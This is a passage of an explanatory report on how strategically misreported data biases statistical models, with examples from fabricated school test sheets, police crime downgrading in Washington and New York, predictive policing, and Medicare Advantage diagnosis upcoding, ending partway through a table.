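The teachers seem to have been saving effort. Their pay hardly depended on performance, and the agency never released individual pupils' scores. In the manipulated classes, nearly all answers to both easy and hard questions were correct, whereas a teacher who wanted to raise the average without attracting attention would have falsified only the hard ones. Angrist and colleagues conclude that these teachers filled in whole answer sheets without looking at what the children had written. A false effect can therefore arise without widespread shading if a minority of reporters fabricate data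 and their share varies with the feature.

Another possible explanation is that monitors stopped pupils from cheating. Angrist and colleagues reply that copying should be easier in large classes, where manipulation was rarer. Parents might also have moved their children to schools where classes were about to split. Some family characteristics do differ around the class-size caps, but only those that school staff recorded, and mostly in schools without monitors. Careless form-filling is therefore the more likely cause.

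The evidence that manipulation inflated the estimate is stronger than the evidence that class size makes no difference to learning in Italy. In the South, the margin of error still allows for a real benefit of up to about 0.08 standard deviations in maths from having ten fewer pupils in a class. In the North and Centre, the apparent benefit was almost the same with a monitor (0.039) as without one (0.042), which is hard to explain if manipulation accounts for the whole benefit there, although the joint estimate is again close to zero.

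A ministry that used the original estimate to plan its spending would have paid for smaller classes in the South. This would have led to more fabricated answer sheets, and the resulting rise in scores would have made the policy look successful.

### Yes/no labels

Many labels record only whether something happened, such as whether a well is contaminated. A reporter cannot shade a single label of this kind, but can hide some of the cases. Let p(x) be the true rate of contamination among wells with features x, and h(x) the probability that the local authority hides a contaminated one. The rate the model learns is

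(1 − h(x)) × p(x).

Suppose 10 per cent of the wells in one area are contaminated and the local authority hides half of them, while in a second area 6 per cent are contaminated and a different authority hides a tenth. The model learns rates of 5 per cent for the first area and 5.4 per cent for the second, so engineers who follow its ranking go to the less contaminated area first. If both authorities had hidden half, the rates would have been too low but in the right order. Police forces that leave crimes unrecorded produce the same kind of labels.

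The reports contain only the product of the two factors. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) studies data in which a "yes" is reliable but a missing "yes" could mean either yes or no. Medical records are like this, because a sick person who never sees a doctor has no diagnosis. Bekker and colleagues note that if the chance of a label can vary freely from case to case, nobody can tell whether a case has no label because the condition is rare or because people seldom record it. Any correction therefore needs an outside assumption about h.

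Reporters can also add false cases. If they turn a fraction *a* of the true "no" cases into "yes" and a fraction *b* of the true "yes" cases into "no", the model learns a "yes" rate of *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p*, where *p* is the true rate. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) gives a more general form of this formula. When *a* and *b* are the same everywhere, all differences in rates shrink by the fraction *a* + *b*, as *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* also explains. Errors unrelated to the features therefore bias the estimated effects, although such errors are harmless when the reports are numbers. Hausman cites simulations in which wrong labels for as few as 2 per cent of cases caused significant bias in large samples.

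False cases are most damaging when true ones are rare. If 1 per cent of patients have a disease and clinics falsely record it for 2 per cent of the rest, the recorded rate is nearly 3 per cent. A model then learns what the disease looks like from recorded cases, about two thirds of which are false.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tests the effect of hidden cases on well-known data sets by changing increasing shares of one group's "yes" labels to "no". It measures balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on true "yes" cases and on true "no" cases. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants in which the groups were defined by race, hiding a fifth of the "yes" labels made no real difference to a logistic regression's score (0.68 against 0.67). Hiding four fifths lowered the score to 0.58, and hiding all of them lowered it to 0.55, not far above the 0.5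 expected from guessing. On Adult, a set of census records, hiding every "yes" label for one gender lowered balanced accuracy by only about 4 points.

The slow start probably occurs because such a model predicts "yes" whenever its estimated probability exceeds one half. If a group's true rate is 70 per cent, hiding a fifth of its cases lowers the reported rate to 56 per cent, which still gives a "yes". The prediction would be "no" if four fifths were hidden, since the reported rate would then be 14 per cent. A little hiding can therefore leave yes/no decisions unchanged, except for cases close to the threshold. Rankings are easier to distort, as in the wells example.

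### Falsely reported features

Misreporting a feature can bias a model even when the outcome is recorded accurately. Suppose a bank knows exactly who repaid. Renters default 10 per cent of the time and homeowners 4 per cent, a difference of 6 percentage points. A quarter of the applicants who say they own a home are renting, and they default as often as other renters. Applicants who claim to own therefore default at a rate of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5 per cent. The model learns a difference of only 4.5 points, a quarter less than the true one, because a quarter of the ownership claims are false.

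This rule holds only if the effect is uniform and the false claimants are ordinary renters. If they are riskier than other renters, the learned effect is even smaller. If some owners also describe themselves as renters, the bank also subtracts the share of self-described renters who are owners. Either way, genuine owners lose part of the discount they deserve to the false claimants.

Adding the same amount to everyone's value of a numerical feature changes only the intercept. Random error in the feature shrinks the slope, multiplying it by the variance of the true feature divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Hausman calls this shrinkage the "Iron Law of Econometrics", and cites a review which found that such errors often reduce the estimated return to schooling by 25 to 33 per cent. Systematic under-reporting increases the slope. If people report only half of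 all crimes, Levitt's reasoning implies that the harm per reported crime will appear twice as large as the harm per actual crime.

A biased coefficient does not always make predictions worse. The bank's forecast of 5.5 per cent for self-described owners is right on average, as long as a quarter of them keep lying. But the bank would be wrong to use the 4.5-point difference to decide whether helping renters to buy homes would reduce defaults, or to expect the forecast to hold after applicants learn how much claiming to own a home helps them.

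### Why more data does not help

Collecting more reports reduces random error but not bias. In the railway example, suppose reports scatter around the learned line with a standard deviation of 2 and half the districts have railways. With 16 districts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the railway effect is roughly 2.2 to 6.2, which includes the true value of 3. With 1,600 districts, it narrows to 4.0 to 4.4, which excludes the true value. Millimet and Parmeter make the same point about one-sided errors that depend on the features, and in their simulations even a small amount of such error can cause severe bias.

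More data helps when errors are scattered, and a model can become more accurate than its labels. *Systematic evaluation of common natural language processing techniques to codify clinical notes* describes a model that read 44,002 surgeons' notes and predicted whether each operation had a particular billing code. It disagreed with the recorded code 203 times. An examiner who saw neither the code nor the prediction reviewed those notes, and the model turned out to be right in 198 cases. Occasional clerical slips have little to do with the wording of a note, so the model had no way to learn them. If one hospital had billed the code for every note that contained a certain phrase, the model could have learned to do the same.

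### A test set from the same reporters

As the first section noted, a test against reported values can favour the wrong model. The table shows how large this effect is for the railway districts, assuming that half of them have railways and that only the targets make their reports depart from 2 + 3x. It gives the average squared error of three models, first against reported growth and then against true growth.

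| Model | Error against reports | Error against true growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3x (the truth) | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2.4 + 4.2x | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| 2 + 3x + 2 × target | 0 | 2.00 |

The reports put the three models in exactly the wrong order. A larger test set from the same districts would confirm this order.

Misreporting can also distort tests of fairness. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that when reporters mislabel one group of people more often than another, a classifier with equal error rates for both groups on the reported labels has unequal rates on the true ones. This gap grows as the classifier becomes more accurate on the reported labels, so improving that accuracy can make the classifier less fair. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) notes that statisticians have paid much less attention to outcome errors that differ between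 groups than to other kinds of measurement error.

In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) show experimentally that evaluations can mislead when the training labels and the labels used for checking both contain systematic errors. Klawa has a commercial interest in this result because he works for a company that sells data labelling, but the table above shows why we should expect it. Cook and Klawa also cite a study of well-known benchmarks in which large models looked better than small ones partly because the large models had learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes.

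The remedy is to obtain true values for the test set, even if doing so for the training set is impractical. In *Automated Billing Code Retrieval from MRI Scanner Log Data*, technologists had forgotten some billing codes and falsely charged others. The researchers could not correct all 9,754 training examples by hand, so they corrected only the test set, using the scans, the final reports and the hospital's records. This let them measure the errors of both the model and the technologists. Meertens (2021), in *Misclassification bias in statistical learning*, likewise requires a test set with true classifications before correcting statistics built on a model's output.

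Hospitals often lack such a test set. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* points out that researchers commonly build their "gold standard" labels from the same diagnosis codes whose quality is in doubt. A less laborious method is to have experts review only the cases where the model and the label disagree. In *Detecting Miscoded Diabetes Diagnosis Codes in Electronic Health Records for Quality Improvement*, three physicians reviewed such cases without seeing the label or the model's prediction, and the study of surgeons' notes used a similar check. This finds scattered errors but misses the most important ones, because if the model has learned a systematic lie, it agrees with the label and the case never reaches the reviewers.

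### What retraining changes

So far the reporters have behaved the same way whatever the model learned. Once someone uses the model to make decisions, reporters have a reason to respond to it, and their new reports become the next round of training data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe this loop in general terms in *Performative Prediction*. Each model produces its own distribution of data, and retraining fits the next model to the data the last one produced. They call a model performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model.

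A model retrained on misreported data can settle on a stable forecast that is wrong. Suppose a ministry uses a model's forecast as each district's growth target for the following year. True growth is always 5. Officials want to beat the target by one point, and they overstate growth by half the gap between the true figure and that goal. The first model, trained on honest reports, forecasts 5. Officials aim for 6 and report 5.5, so the retrained model forecasts 5.5. They then aim for 6.5 and report 5.75, and the next year they report 5.875. The forecasts level off at 6, because a forecast of 6 leads officials to report 6. The gap between forecast and reported growth shrinks every year, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, while the forecast moves further from true growth.

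Whether and where the loop settles depends on how strongly reporters respond. If officials' lies covered 80 per cent of the distance, reports would settle at 9. If they covered all of it, every report would be a point above the last forecast and the figures would rise for ever. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if the data shift little enough when the model changes, given a loss function that is smooth and curves upwards steeply enough around its minimum. Without those conditions, retraining can fail to converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts at least one half and 1 when it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

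A stable model also may not be the one with the smallest error on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast. With one choice of their parameters, a forecast of 70 per cent is correct before anyone acts on it. Retraining raises the forecast to 77 per cent, where it stays because the event then happens 77 per cent of the time. But the model with the lowest average error forecasts 90 per cent for an event that happens 80 per cent of the time. Its forecasts are less well calibrated, but they push the outcome closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict. Similarly, a developer who minimises error on future reports may prefer a model that leads reporters to lie in predictable ways.

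Retraining is much more useful when reporters can falsify only the features. If the share of home-ownership claims that are false rises from a quarter to a half, self-described owners default at a rate of 7 per cent. A bank that keeps its old model still forecasts 5.5 per cent. Retraining corrects the forecast because the bank observes directly who repays. But it also reduces genuine owners' discount from 4.5 points to 3, when they deserve 6.

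Perdomo and colleagues simulate this kind of loop with data on loan applicants, who can change features such as their number of open credit lines but not their chance of default. Every applicant shifts a given feature by the same amount, which is proportional to the feature's weight in the model. These equal shifts leave the applicants in the right order. Real applicants differ in how easily they can change or invent a credit history, so their ranking can change too.

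Later work has made stability easier to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches stability no matter how the data respond to the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) explains that the stable solution is a random mixture of models. In the alternating example, a developer could switch at random between predicting one half and predicting slightly less. Ones and zeros would then appear equally often, and no single prediction would have done better on average. The same paper aims to reach stability in few deployments, which matters because each round of the ministry's loop would take a year.

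None of these methods would bring the ministry's forecast of 6 back down to 5, because they measure a model's error on the data its deployment produces, which here are the officials' reports. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a training set will not reflect how a model performs after deployment. When the labels are reports, data collected after deployment will not reflect the model's performance either, unless someone measures growth independently.

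## What happens when crime figures that police are judged on become training data?

Police commanders supply the crime figures that their superiors use to judge them. For most offences nobody else measures the same thing, so a developer who trains a model on these figures can usually test it only against more police figures.

### Moving an offence out of the count

The police department in Washington, D.C., publishes daily counts of nine kinds of felony. The officer who answers a call classifies the offence, a supervisor approves the classification, and the incident enters the public count only if it fits one of the nine categories. Police can therefore lower the count without deleting any records, by classifying a crime as a similar offence that isn't on the list.

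In testimony in the House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a Washington police commander described a case in which someone fired a gun without hitting anyone. The commander treated it as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which counts toward the crime figures police are judged on. A superior then passed on word from an executive assistant chief that it was endangerment with a firearm, which doesn't count.

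There are many such neighbouring categories. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) quotes retired New York officers who saw a robbery split into a larceny and an assault, both minor offences, and thefts recorded as lost property. According to Mother Jones' *Just Like in "The Wire," Real FBI Crime Stats Are "Juked"* (2012), Milwaukee police recorded a beating that put a two-year-old boy in intensive care for six days as a simple assault, a category meant for a slap or a shove. Officers can also write no report at all.

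Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, explain that theft is the easiest offence to downgrade, because the officer has to put a value on property he cannot see. To downgrade a burglary, the officer must both ignore the break-in and undervalue the goods. Robbery is harder because the victim was there and may object. Homicide is harder still, because the officer would have to explain the body.

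A downgrade alone is not evidence of misreporting, because witnesses change their stories and video may show that an incident was less serious than first reported. Such corrections should go in both directions, though not necessarily equally often, and there is no obvious reason for them to become more one-sided when a new chief arrives.

### Washington under Nixon

Richard Nixon campaigned for president in 1968 on cutting crime and proposed Washington as a model city for law enforcement. Jerry Wilson, who became the city's police chief in August 1969, reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime. Washington's total for the seven serious crimes in the FBI's national index then fell from 62,229 in 1969 to 59,311 in 1970. The index excluded thefts of property worth less than $50, and a drop in thefts at or above that value accounted for 2,094 of the 2,918 fewer crimes.

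A newspaper reporter found thefts that police had valued at about $49 although insurers had paid the victims several hundred dollars more. The police replied that valuation had always been inexact. Seidman and Couzens saw that this could explain a constant rate of error but not a change in the rate, so they looked for a change. Inflation should slowly push more thefts above $50, and in other large cities the share above $50 did tend to rise. In Washington it rose until 1969 and then fell sharply.

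The monthly figures show the same break. In the two years before Wilson's appointment, large and small thefts rose and fell together, and the number of large thefts accounted for about 81 per cent of the variation in small ones. Afterwards it accounted for about 9 per cent. The formal test gives overwhelming evidence of a break, but it overstates the certainty because the errors in neighbouring months were correlated, as Seidman and Couzens acknowledge.

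The police offered an innocent explanation. Stations used to record many thefts of $5 or less in a separate complaint book, and Wilson had abolished the book, which added small thefts to the official figures. Seidman and Couzens tested this by removing all thefts under $5, and the pattern hardly changed. Nixon's anti-crime programme may still have deterred large thefts more than small ones, but it is hard to see why it would, since often nobody knows whether a theft is large or small until the police value the stolen goods.

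An audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Ernst partly supports them. The firm sampled thefts that police had valued at between $35 and $65 and estimated the correct values. In the year to June 1972, 35 of the 96 thefts recorded below $50 belonged above it, while only 3 of the 53 recorded above $50 belonged below. Honest errors would probably have been more balanced. But the auditors relied partly on victims' own valuations that year, and insured victims have a reason to exaggerate. The audit also covered only July 1969 to June 1972, almost all of it under Wilson, so it couldn't show whether undervaluation had increased after his appointment.

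Comparing large and small thefts cannot detect misreporting that stays constant throughout the period or affects both categories equally. Seidman and Couzens found similar patterns in Baltimore and in five of 27 other cities, but they did not conclude that the remaining cities reported honestly. In 1973 the FBI began counting all thefts regardless of value, which removed the reason to undervalue them.

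### Washington in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 President Trump took temporary control of Washington's police, saying that violent crime was getting worse and that officials had manipulated the figures. Several inquiries followed.

In December 2025, Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee made the main allegation against the police chief, Pamela Smith. After interviewing eight current and former district commanders, they alleged that she had pressed commanders to lower the publicly reported crime figures and that commanders had been told many times to downgrade offences. Smith has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics.

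Democratic staff drew the opposite conclusion from the same eight interviews. They argue in the House Oversight Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) that nobody directed commanders to manipulate data intentionally. One commander reported not having experienced such pressure. Another, whom the Republicans quote on the leadership's wish for the lowest possible figures, told the same investigators that hiding crimes would be self-defeating because the chief would move officers to other districts. These statements are compatible, since a commander can feel pressure to lower the figures and have a reason to resist it. Choosing between the two accounts would require the full transcripts, which the Republicans had not published when the Democrats replied.

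Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for Washington, also said that her office had reviewed almost 6,000 police reports and interviewed over 50 witnesses, and that "a significant number of reports had been misclassified", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*. She brought no charges. The House Oversight Democrats cite a leaked draft in which prosecutors found only six incidents that police had wrongly recorded as endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been recorded as assault with a dangerous weapon. If that is right, the downgrade in the commander's example was rare among the reports that prosecutors reviewed, though other kinds may have been common.

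The police department's internal investigation went further than either congressional report in accusing individuals. It led to the proposed firing of 13 senior officials, according to NOTUS, which reviewed the unpublished 554-page file for *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*. Investigators accused some officials of pressing officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, and others of improperly editing reports. They concluded that Smith's treatment of her staff had harmed the department, but did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. In July 2026, AP reported that eleven of the officials were still on leave and two had left the department. Disciplinary proceedings were continuing, so the claims against them remain accusations.

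The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (published 28 July 2026) found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" in the department's controls between 2015 and 2025. The department had closed the independent unit that compared each offence category with the officer's written account in about 2013. Authorised users could change the offence on an approved report without getting a second approval or notifying the officer who wrote it. The software logged these changes, but no unit routinely checked the logs.

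Weak controls make misreporting easier and less risky, but they don't show how much occurred. Some staff told the inspectors that supervisors had influenced classifications to fit the trends they wanted, but the inspectors did not set out to test the accuracy of past figures. To correct those figures, a developer would need the rate of misclassification for each offence and district, preferably from a random sample of reports.

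Homicide counts provide a partial check on the trend. Homicides in Washington have fallen every year since 2023, according to police data that NOTUS cites. This makes Trump's claim that violent crime as a whole was rising unlikely, but it doesn't show that assaults fell as much as the police reported. Homicide counts also can't be used to correct the figures for other crimes precisely, because they are too small. The police counted 126 homicides in 2025, or about ten a month, and chance alone would typically move a monthly count of that size by about three. The FBI's figure for the year was 116, and the D.C. Office of the Inspector General considers both totals correct under their different counting rules.

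Under Nixon, too, officials may have exaggerated a decline in crime that was partly real. Murders in Washington fell by 23 per cent between 1969 and 1970, from 287 to 221.

Comparing police reports with emergency calls would be a broader check, because a separate agency logs the calls before the police classify anything. In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to record three calls under one case number, believing they concerned a single event. The dispatcher questioned this, and the calls turned out to concern three burglaries. The inspector general recommended regularly comparing calls with police reports. The police accepted the rest of the recommendations but declined this part, arguing that operators do not classify calls by criminal law and that a brief call will often differ from what officers find. That is a good reason not to treat every difference as an error, but calls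 that lead to no report would still be worth examining.

### What New York's retired officers remember

Surveys of former police officers can suggest how common misreporting is, but they cannot measure its effect on the figures. In 1994, New York introduced Compstat, a management system in which senior officers hold regular meetings to question commanders about crime in their areas. Eterno and Silverman first surveyed about 400 retired commanders, most of whom described enormous pressure to under-report or misclassify serious crimes, according to Mother Jones.

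In 2012 they and Verma emailed a survey to 4,069 retirees of all ranks, received 1,962 replies and analysed 1,770. Among officers who had retired before Compstat, 30 per cent had personal knowledge of at least one crime report changed to make the numbers look better. The share was 34.5 per cent among those who retired between 1994 and 2001, and 55.5 per cent among those who retired between 2002 and 2012. Perceived pressure to downgrade serious crimes also rose over the three periods, from 3.8 to 4.2 to 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 10.

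The survey measures how many officers knew of manipulation, and several officers may have known of the same altered report. Eterno and colleagues think such overlap is unlikely because the respondents worked in many places and years, but they accept that some knowledge could be second-hand. Respondents may also have misremembered events. The sample could be biased too, because it includes only people who joined a voluntary database and then replied to the survey. Members had offered to help the department in emergencies, which might make them more favourable to it, but retirees with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

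Another weakness of the comparison between periods is that later retirees had more time to learn of an altered report. Everyone who retired after Compstat began was told to consider only events from 1994 onwards, which gave someone who left in 1998 four years and someone who left in 2010 sixteen. This could explain part of the jump from 34.5 to 55.5 per cent, but not why the last group also had a higher percentage than the officers who retired before Compstat, who answered for their whole careers.

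Hospital records are only weak evidence for the officers' account. Emergency-room visits for assault in New York rose by 90 per cent between 1999 and 2006 while police figures fell, but hospitals probably recorded the causes of injuries less completely in 1999 than in 2006. The hospital data include only 224 visits for gun assaults in 1999, when the city had more than 600 murders.

### When reported crime misstates a policy's effect

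*Juking the Stats* (Gibilisco and Horz, 2026) uses game theory to study how police, offenders and the public respond to one another. In the model, an offender may commit a crime, and an enforcer chooses how hard to work and what to report. The enforcer may misreport because the figures affect its reputation. The published figures can be too low or too high, depending on the conditions.

One of their results is that making manipulation more costly can increase misreporting. This cannot happen in the first section's model, where the lie is w/k and the reward w is fixed, so raising the cost k always shrinks the lie. But if the reward also rises, the lie can grow. For example, it grows from 0.5 to 0.6 if k rises from 4 to 5 while w rises from 2 to 3. The reward may rise because a low crime figure can earn police more credit when people believe it is hard to fake. That alone need not outweigh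 the higher cost, but offending and police effort can also change in their model. The result shows that stricter controls can backfire in theory, but gives no reason to expect that they usually do.

Gibilisco and Horz also show that a policy's effect on reported crime can be larger or smaller than its effect on true crime. Suppose a city has 100 serious assaults, police hide 20 per cent of them, and a new policy reduces the true number to 60. The apparent effect depends on how many of those 60 assaults the police hide.

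| Share hidden after the policy | Reported assaults, before and after | Reported fall | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 80 to 60 | 25 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 80 to 48 | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 80 to 36 | 55 per cent | 40 per cent |

Pirro argued that because the old figures were too low, Trump must have "reduced crime even more than originally thought" (Fox 5 DC, *Pirro says Trump reduced DC crime 'more than originally thought'*). That is true of the percentage fall if police hid a smaller share of crimes after he intervened, as in the first row. If they hid the same share, the percentage fall is unchanged and only the number of crimes prevented is larger than thought. If they hid a considerably larger share, the claim is false.

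Changes in victims' reporting can also conceal a policy's effect, even when the police record everything correctly. *Community Engagement and Public Safety* examines a US programme that involved local police in detecting unauthorised immigrants. Hispanic victims became less likely to report crimes and offending against them increased, but the number of reported crimes did not change. A model trained on those reports would estimate that the programme had no effect on crime.

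Better recording can look like a rise in crime. Seidman and Couzens recount that recorded major crimes in Philadelphia rose from 16,773 in 1951 to 28,560 in 1953, after a new police commissioner discovered that his predecessors had faked the records. Washington's police plan to have a new review unit fully working by the start of 2027. If the unit corrects many cases in which crimes were recorded as less serious offenses, a forecasting model trained on data from before and after the change will treat some of the correction as a rise in crime.

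### Predictive policing

Predictive policing systems forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Systems that forecast places generally estimate the risk in each small area from past records. Some assume that each crime temporarily raises the chance of another nearby. Downgrading a robbery to a lesser offence can then lower the forecast in two ways, because the system misses both the robbery and the extra risk of others nearby.

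The damage depends on whether some districts hide a larger share of their crimes than others. Suppose two districts each have 100 robberies, but one records 90 and the other 60. A system that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded robberies sends 60 per cent of patrols to the first district and 40 per cent to the second. The commander who hid more crimes gets lower figures and fewer officers, as the Washington commander feared. If the extra patrols in the first district discover more crimes, the gap in the records will widen.

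*To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) demonstrated this kind of loop with drug offences in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac ran a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system, on police records. They compared those records with an estimate of drug use based on a national survey and the city's population. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but recorded offences were concentrated in a few largely non-white and poorer areas. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. When Lum and Isaac simulated 20 per cent more recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent police, its forecasts for those places rose further.

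The difference between the records and the survey comes from real data, but the feedback was simulated, and its 20 per cent figure was an assumption. Drug use at home is also an imperfect measure of where police could find offences, since dealing may be more concentrated. PredPol's maker said it excluded drug offences because they depend so heavily on where officers look. More importantly, the resulting map can be misleading even if no officer misreports anything, because police can accurately record what they find while choosing where to search.

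In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) deal more directly with falsified records. They define dirty data to include deliberately manipulated crime figures as well as records of biased or unlawful arrests. They identified 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive systems while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful policing. They argue that in nine of these, data from the period of misconduct could have entered the systems. Their evidence, which comes from public documents, establishes a serious risk of contaminated training data. They did not retrain a system on corrected data to see how its forecasts changed, so the paper does not measure the size of the resulting error.

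Training on victims' reports instead of arrests may not solve the problem, because reporting rates differ between districts. In *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on how often people in each district became victims and how often victims went to the police. The predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime but little reporting, towards districts with high or medium crime and more reporting. Because the crimes were simulated, the study shows that differences in reporting can distort predictions, but not that they did so in a deployed system. Downgrading would add another distortion, because the police still choose the category after a victim reports a crime.

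None of the three papers measures how deliberate downgrading affected a deployed model. Measuring this would require the original reports, the corrected categories and the forecasts a system made from each.

Several of the best-known systems have shut down. Chicago stopped using its list of people at risk of involvement in shootings in 2019, and Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. That year The Markup, a news organisation, checked 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than one in 200 matched a crime later reported to the police. Misreporting need not be the cause of the low match rate, since it is hard to predict a particular crime at a particular place and time even with perfect records.

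Forecasting of this kind continues. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will offend, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places. In August 2025 the British government announced plans to build, by 2030, a map that would use data from police, councils and social services to predict where crime is likely to occur in England and Wales.

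## What does Medicare Advantage show about a payment model fed by the insurers it pays?

Most crimes have no second set of figures that could expose a false one, but researchers can compare the diagnoses that American health insurers report with records on millions of similar patients, kept by doctors who gain much less from those diagnoses. This lets researchers estimate how much insurers inflate their reports, and what happens when a model's coefficients are also the prices that Medicare pays the reporters.

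Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some disabled people, covers more than 69 million people. In traditional Medicare, the government generally pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer an amount based on each member's expected needs, and the insurer keeps whatever it does not spend. If the amount were the same for everyone, insurers would profit most by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. Medicare therefore pays more for members with costly conditions, a practice called risk adjustment.

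### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

The government fits a regression of medical costs on age, sex and diagnoses, using the records of people in traditional Medicare. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (Enache and Rose, 2026) describes the current formula as ordinary least squares with yes/no features, 115 of which represent health conditions. Medicare adds up the coefficients that apply to a member to get a risk score and multiplies a benchmark payment by that score.

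Suppose the benchmark is $12,000 and a woman's age and sex give her a score of 0.5. Her insurer receives $6,000. If it also reports a condition with a coefficient of 0.3, it receives $9,600. The insurer gets the extra $3,600 whether or not she is treated for the condition.

An insurer can also gain by reporting a more severe form of a condition. For example, the formula has separate features for mild, moderate and severe dementia, and Medicare pays for only one of them per member. Some combinations of conditions, such as diabetes with congestive heart failure, raise the payment further.

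Insurers can report more diagnoses without reporting false ones. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) quotes a RAND Corporation definition of upcoding as any coding above the level that would occur if payment did not depend on it. By that definition, an insurer that sends a nurse to look for unrecorded heart failure and finds a real case would be upcoding but not misreporting, because the diagnosis is true. Most estimates of upcoding are estimates of coding intensity, the term researchers use for the amount of coding, whether true or false.

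### How much more private insurers report

Comparing average risk scores in the two programmes can hide inflation, because people choose which one to join. Suppose everyone in a county has traditional Medicare and the average score is 1. The healthier 40 per cent, whose average is 0.9, then move to private plans that inflate their scores by 10 per cent. The private average is now 0.99 and the average among those who stayed is about 1.07, so private members still look healthier. But the county's average has risen to 1.036, although nobody's health has changed.

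In a study released in 2015 and published in its final version in 2020, the economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton compared counties where private enrolment grew at different rates between 2006 and 2011. They tested whether a county's average score across both programmes rose with private enrolment. Movement between the programmes cannot change that average unless the programmes record the same people differently. They estimated that private plans gave their members scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The scores were most inflated at insurers closely integrated with doctors, such as physician-owned insurers, according to UT Austin's *upcoding inflates medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015).

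The timing of the rise in average risk scores makes it unlikely that counties with growing private enrolment were also getting sicker. A risk score uses the previous year's diagnoses, so people who switch to a private plan are scored on their old diagnoses for a year, and average scores rose a year after enrolment did. The part of the score that depends on age and sex, which insurers can't inflate, did not rise with enrolment.

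The range of 6 to 16 per cent is a gap between two programmes, neither of which records diagnoses perfectly. Doctors in traditional Medicare leave out many conditions, as Enache and Rose point out, which makes private insurers' coding look more excessive than it is. Traditional Medicare also has some upcoding, since providers can gain by billing for more complex services. Joiner, Lin and Pantano (2024), in *Upcoding in medicare*, report that estimates of its cost vary widely, partly because researchers use different methods for different services. If this upcoding also adds diagnoses to patients' records, it makes the gap look smaller than it is.

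Dollar estimates differ far more. UT Austin put the cost at over $2 billion a year in 2015. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, projected $40 billion for 2025. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites $50 billion without giving the period it covers.

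Most of the difference between $2 billion and $40 billion probably comes from the growth of private plans and from the deduction Medicare makes for their heavier coding. Medicare paid private insurers roughly $150 billion a year in the mid-2010s, so scores that were 6 per cent too high would have cost about $9 billion. The $2 billion is presumably what was left after the deduction, an across-the-board cut that by law is now at least 5.9 per cent. Such a cut makes the remaining overpayment very sensitive to how inflated the scores are. If scores are 7 per cent too high, a 5.9 per cent cut leaves them 0.7 per cent too high. If they are 15 per cent too high, it leaves them 8.2 per cent too high, so roughly doubling the inflation makes the overpayment about twelve times as large. Private plans have also grown from about a quarter of Medicare's members in 2011 to more than half. They now cost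 around half a trillion dollars a year, and $40 billion is about 8 per cent of that.

The size of the gap is also evidence about who is misreporting. The US Department of Justice has accused most of the major insurers of billing fraud at least once in recent years, according to Enache and Rose. Accusations are not proof, but together with the county estimates they suggest that heavier coding is spread across most of the industry, at rates that differ between insurers, rather than confined to a few dishonest firms.

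### Which records should the formula learn from?

If the government fitted the formula to private insurers' reports instead of traditional Medicare's records, that would change who pays for false codes. Suppose a condition adds $10,000 a year to a patient's costs, and two insurers each have 40 members with it. One insurer reports 40 cases, and the other reports 60, of which 20 are false.

A formula fitted on accurate records from traditional Medicare pays $10,000 per code, so every false code costs the government $10,000. In the insurers' data, 20 of the 100 codes belong to people with no extra costs, so a formula fitted on that data pays the average extra cost of $8,000 per code.

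| Records used to fit the formula | Payment per code | Honest insurer's gain or loss | Upcoding insurer's gain | Government's overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
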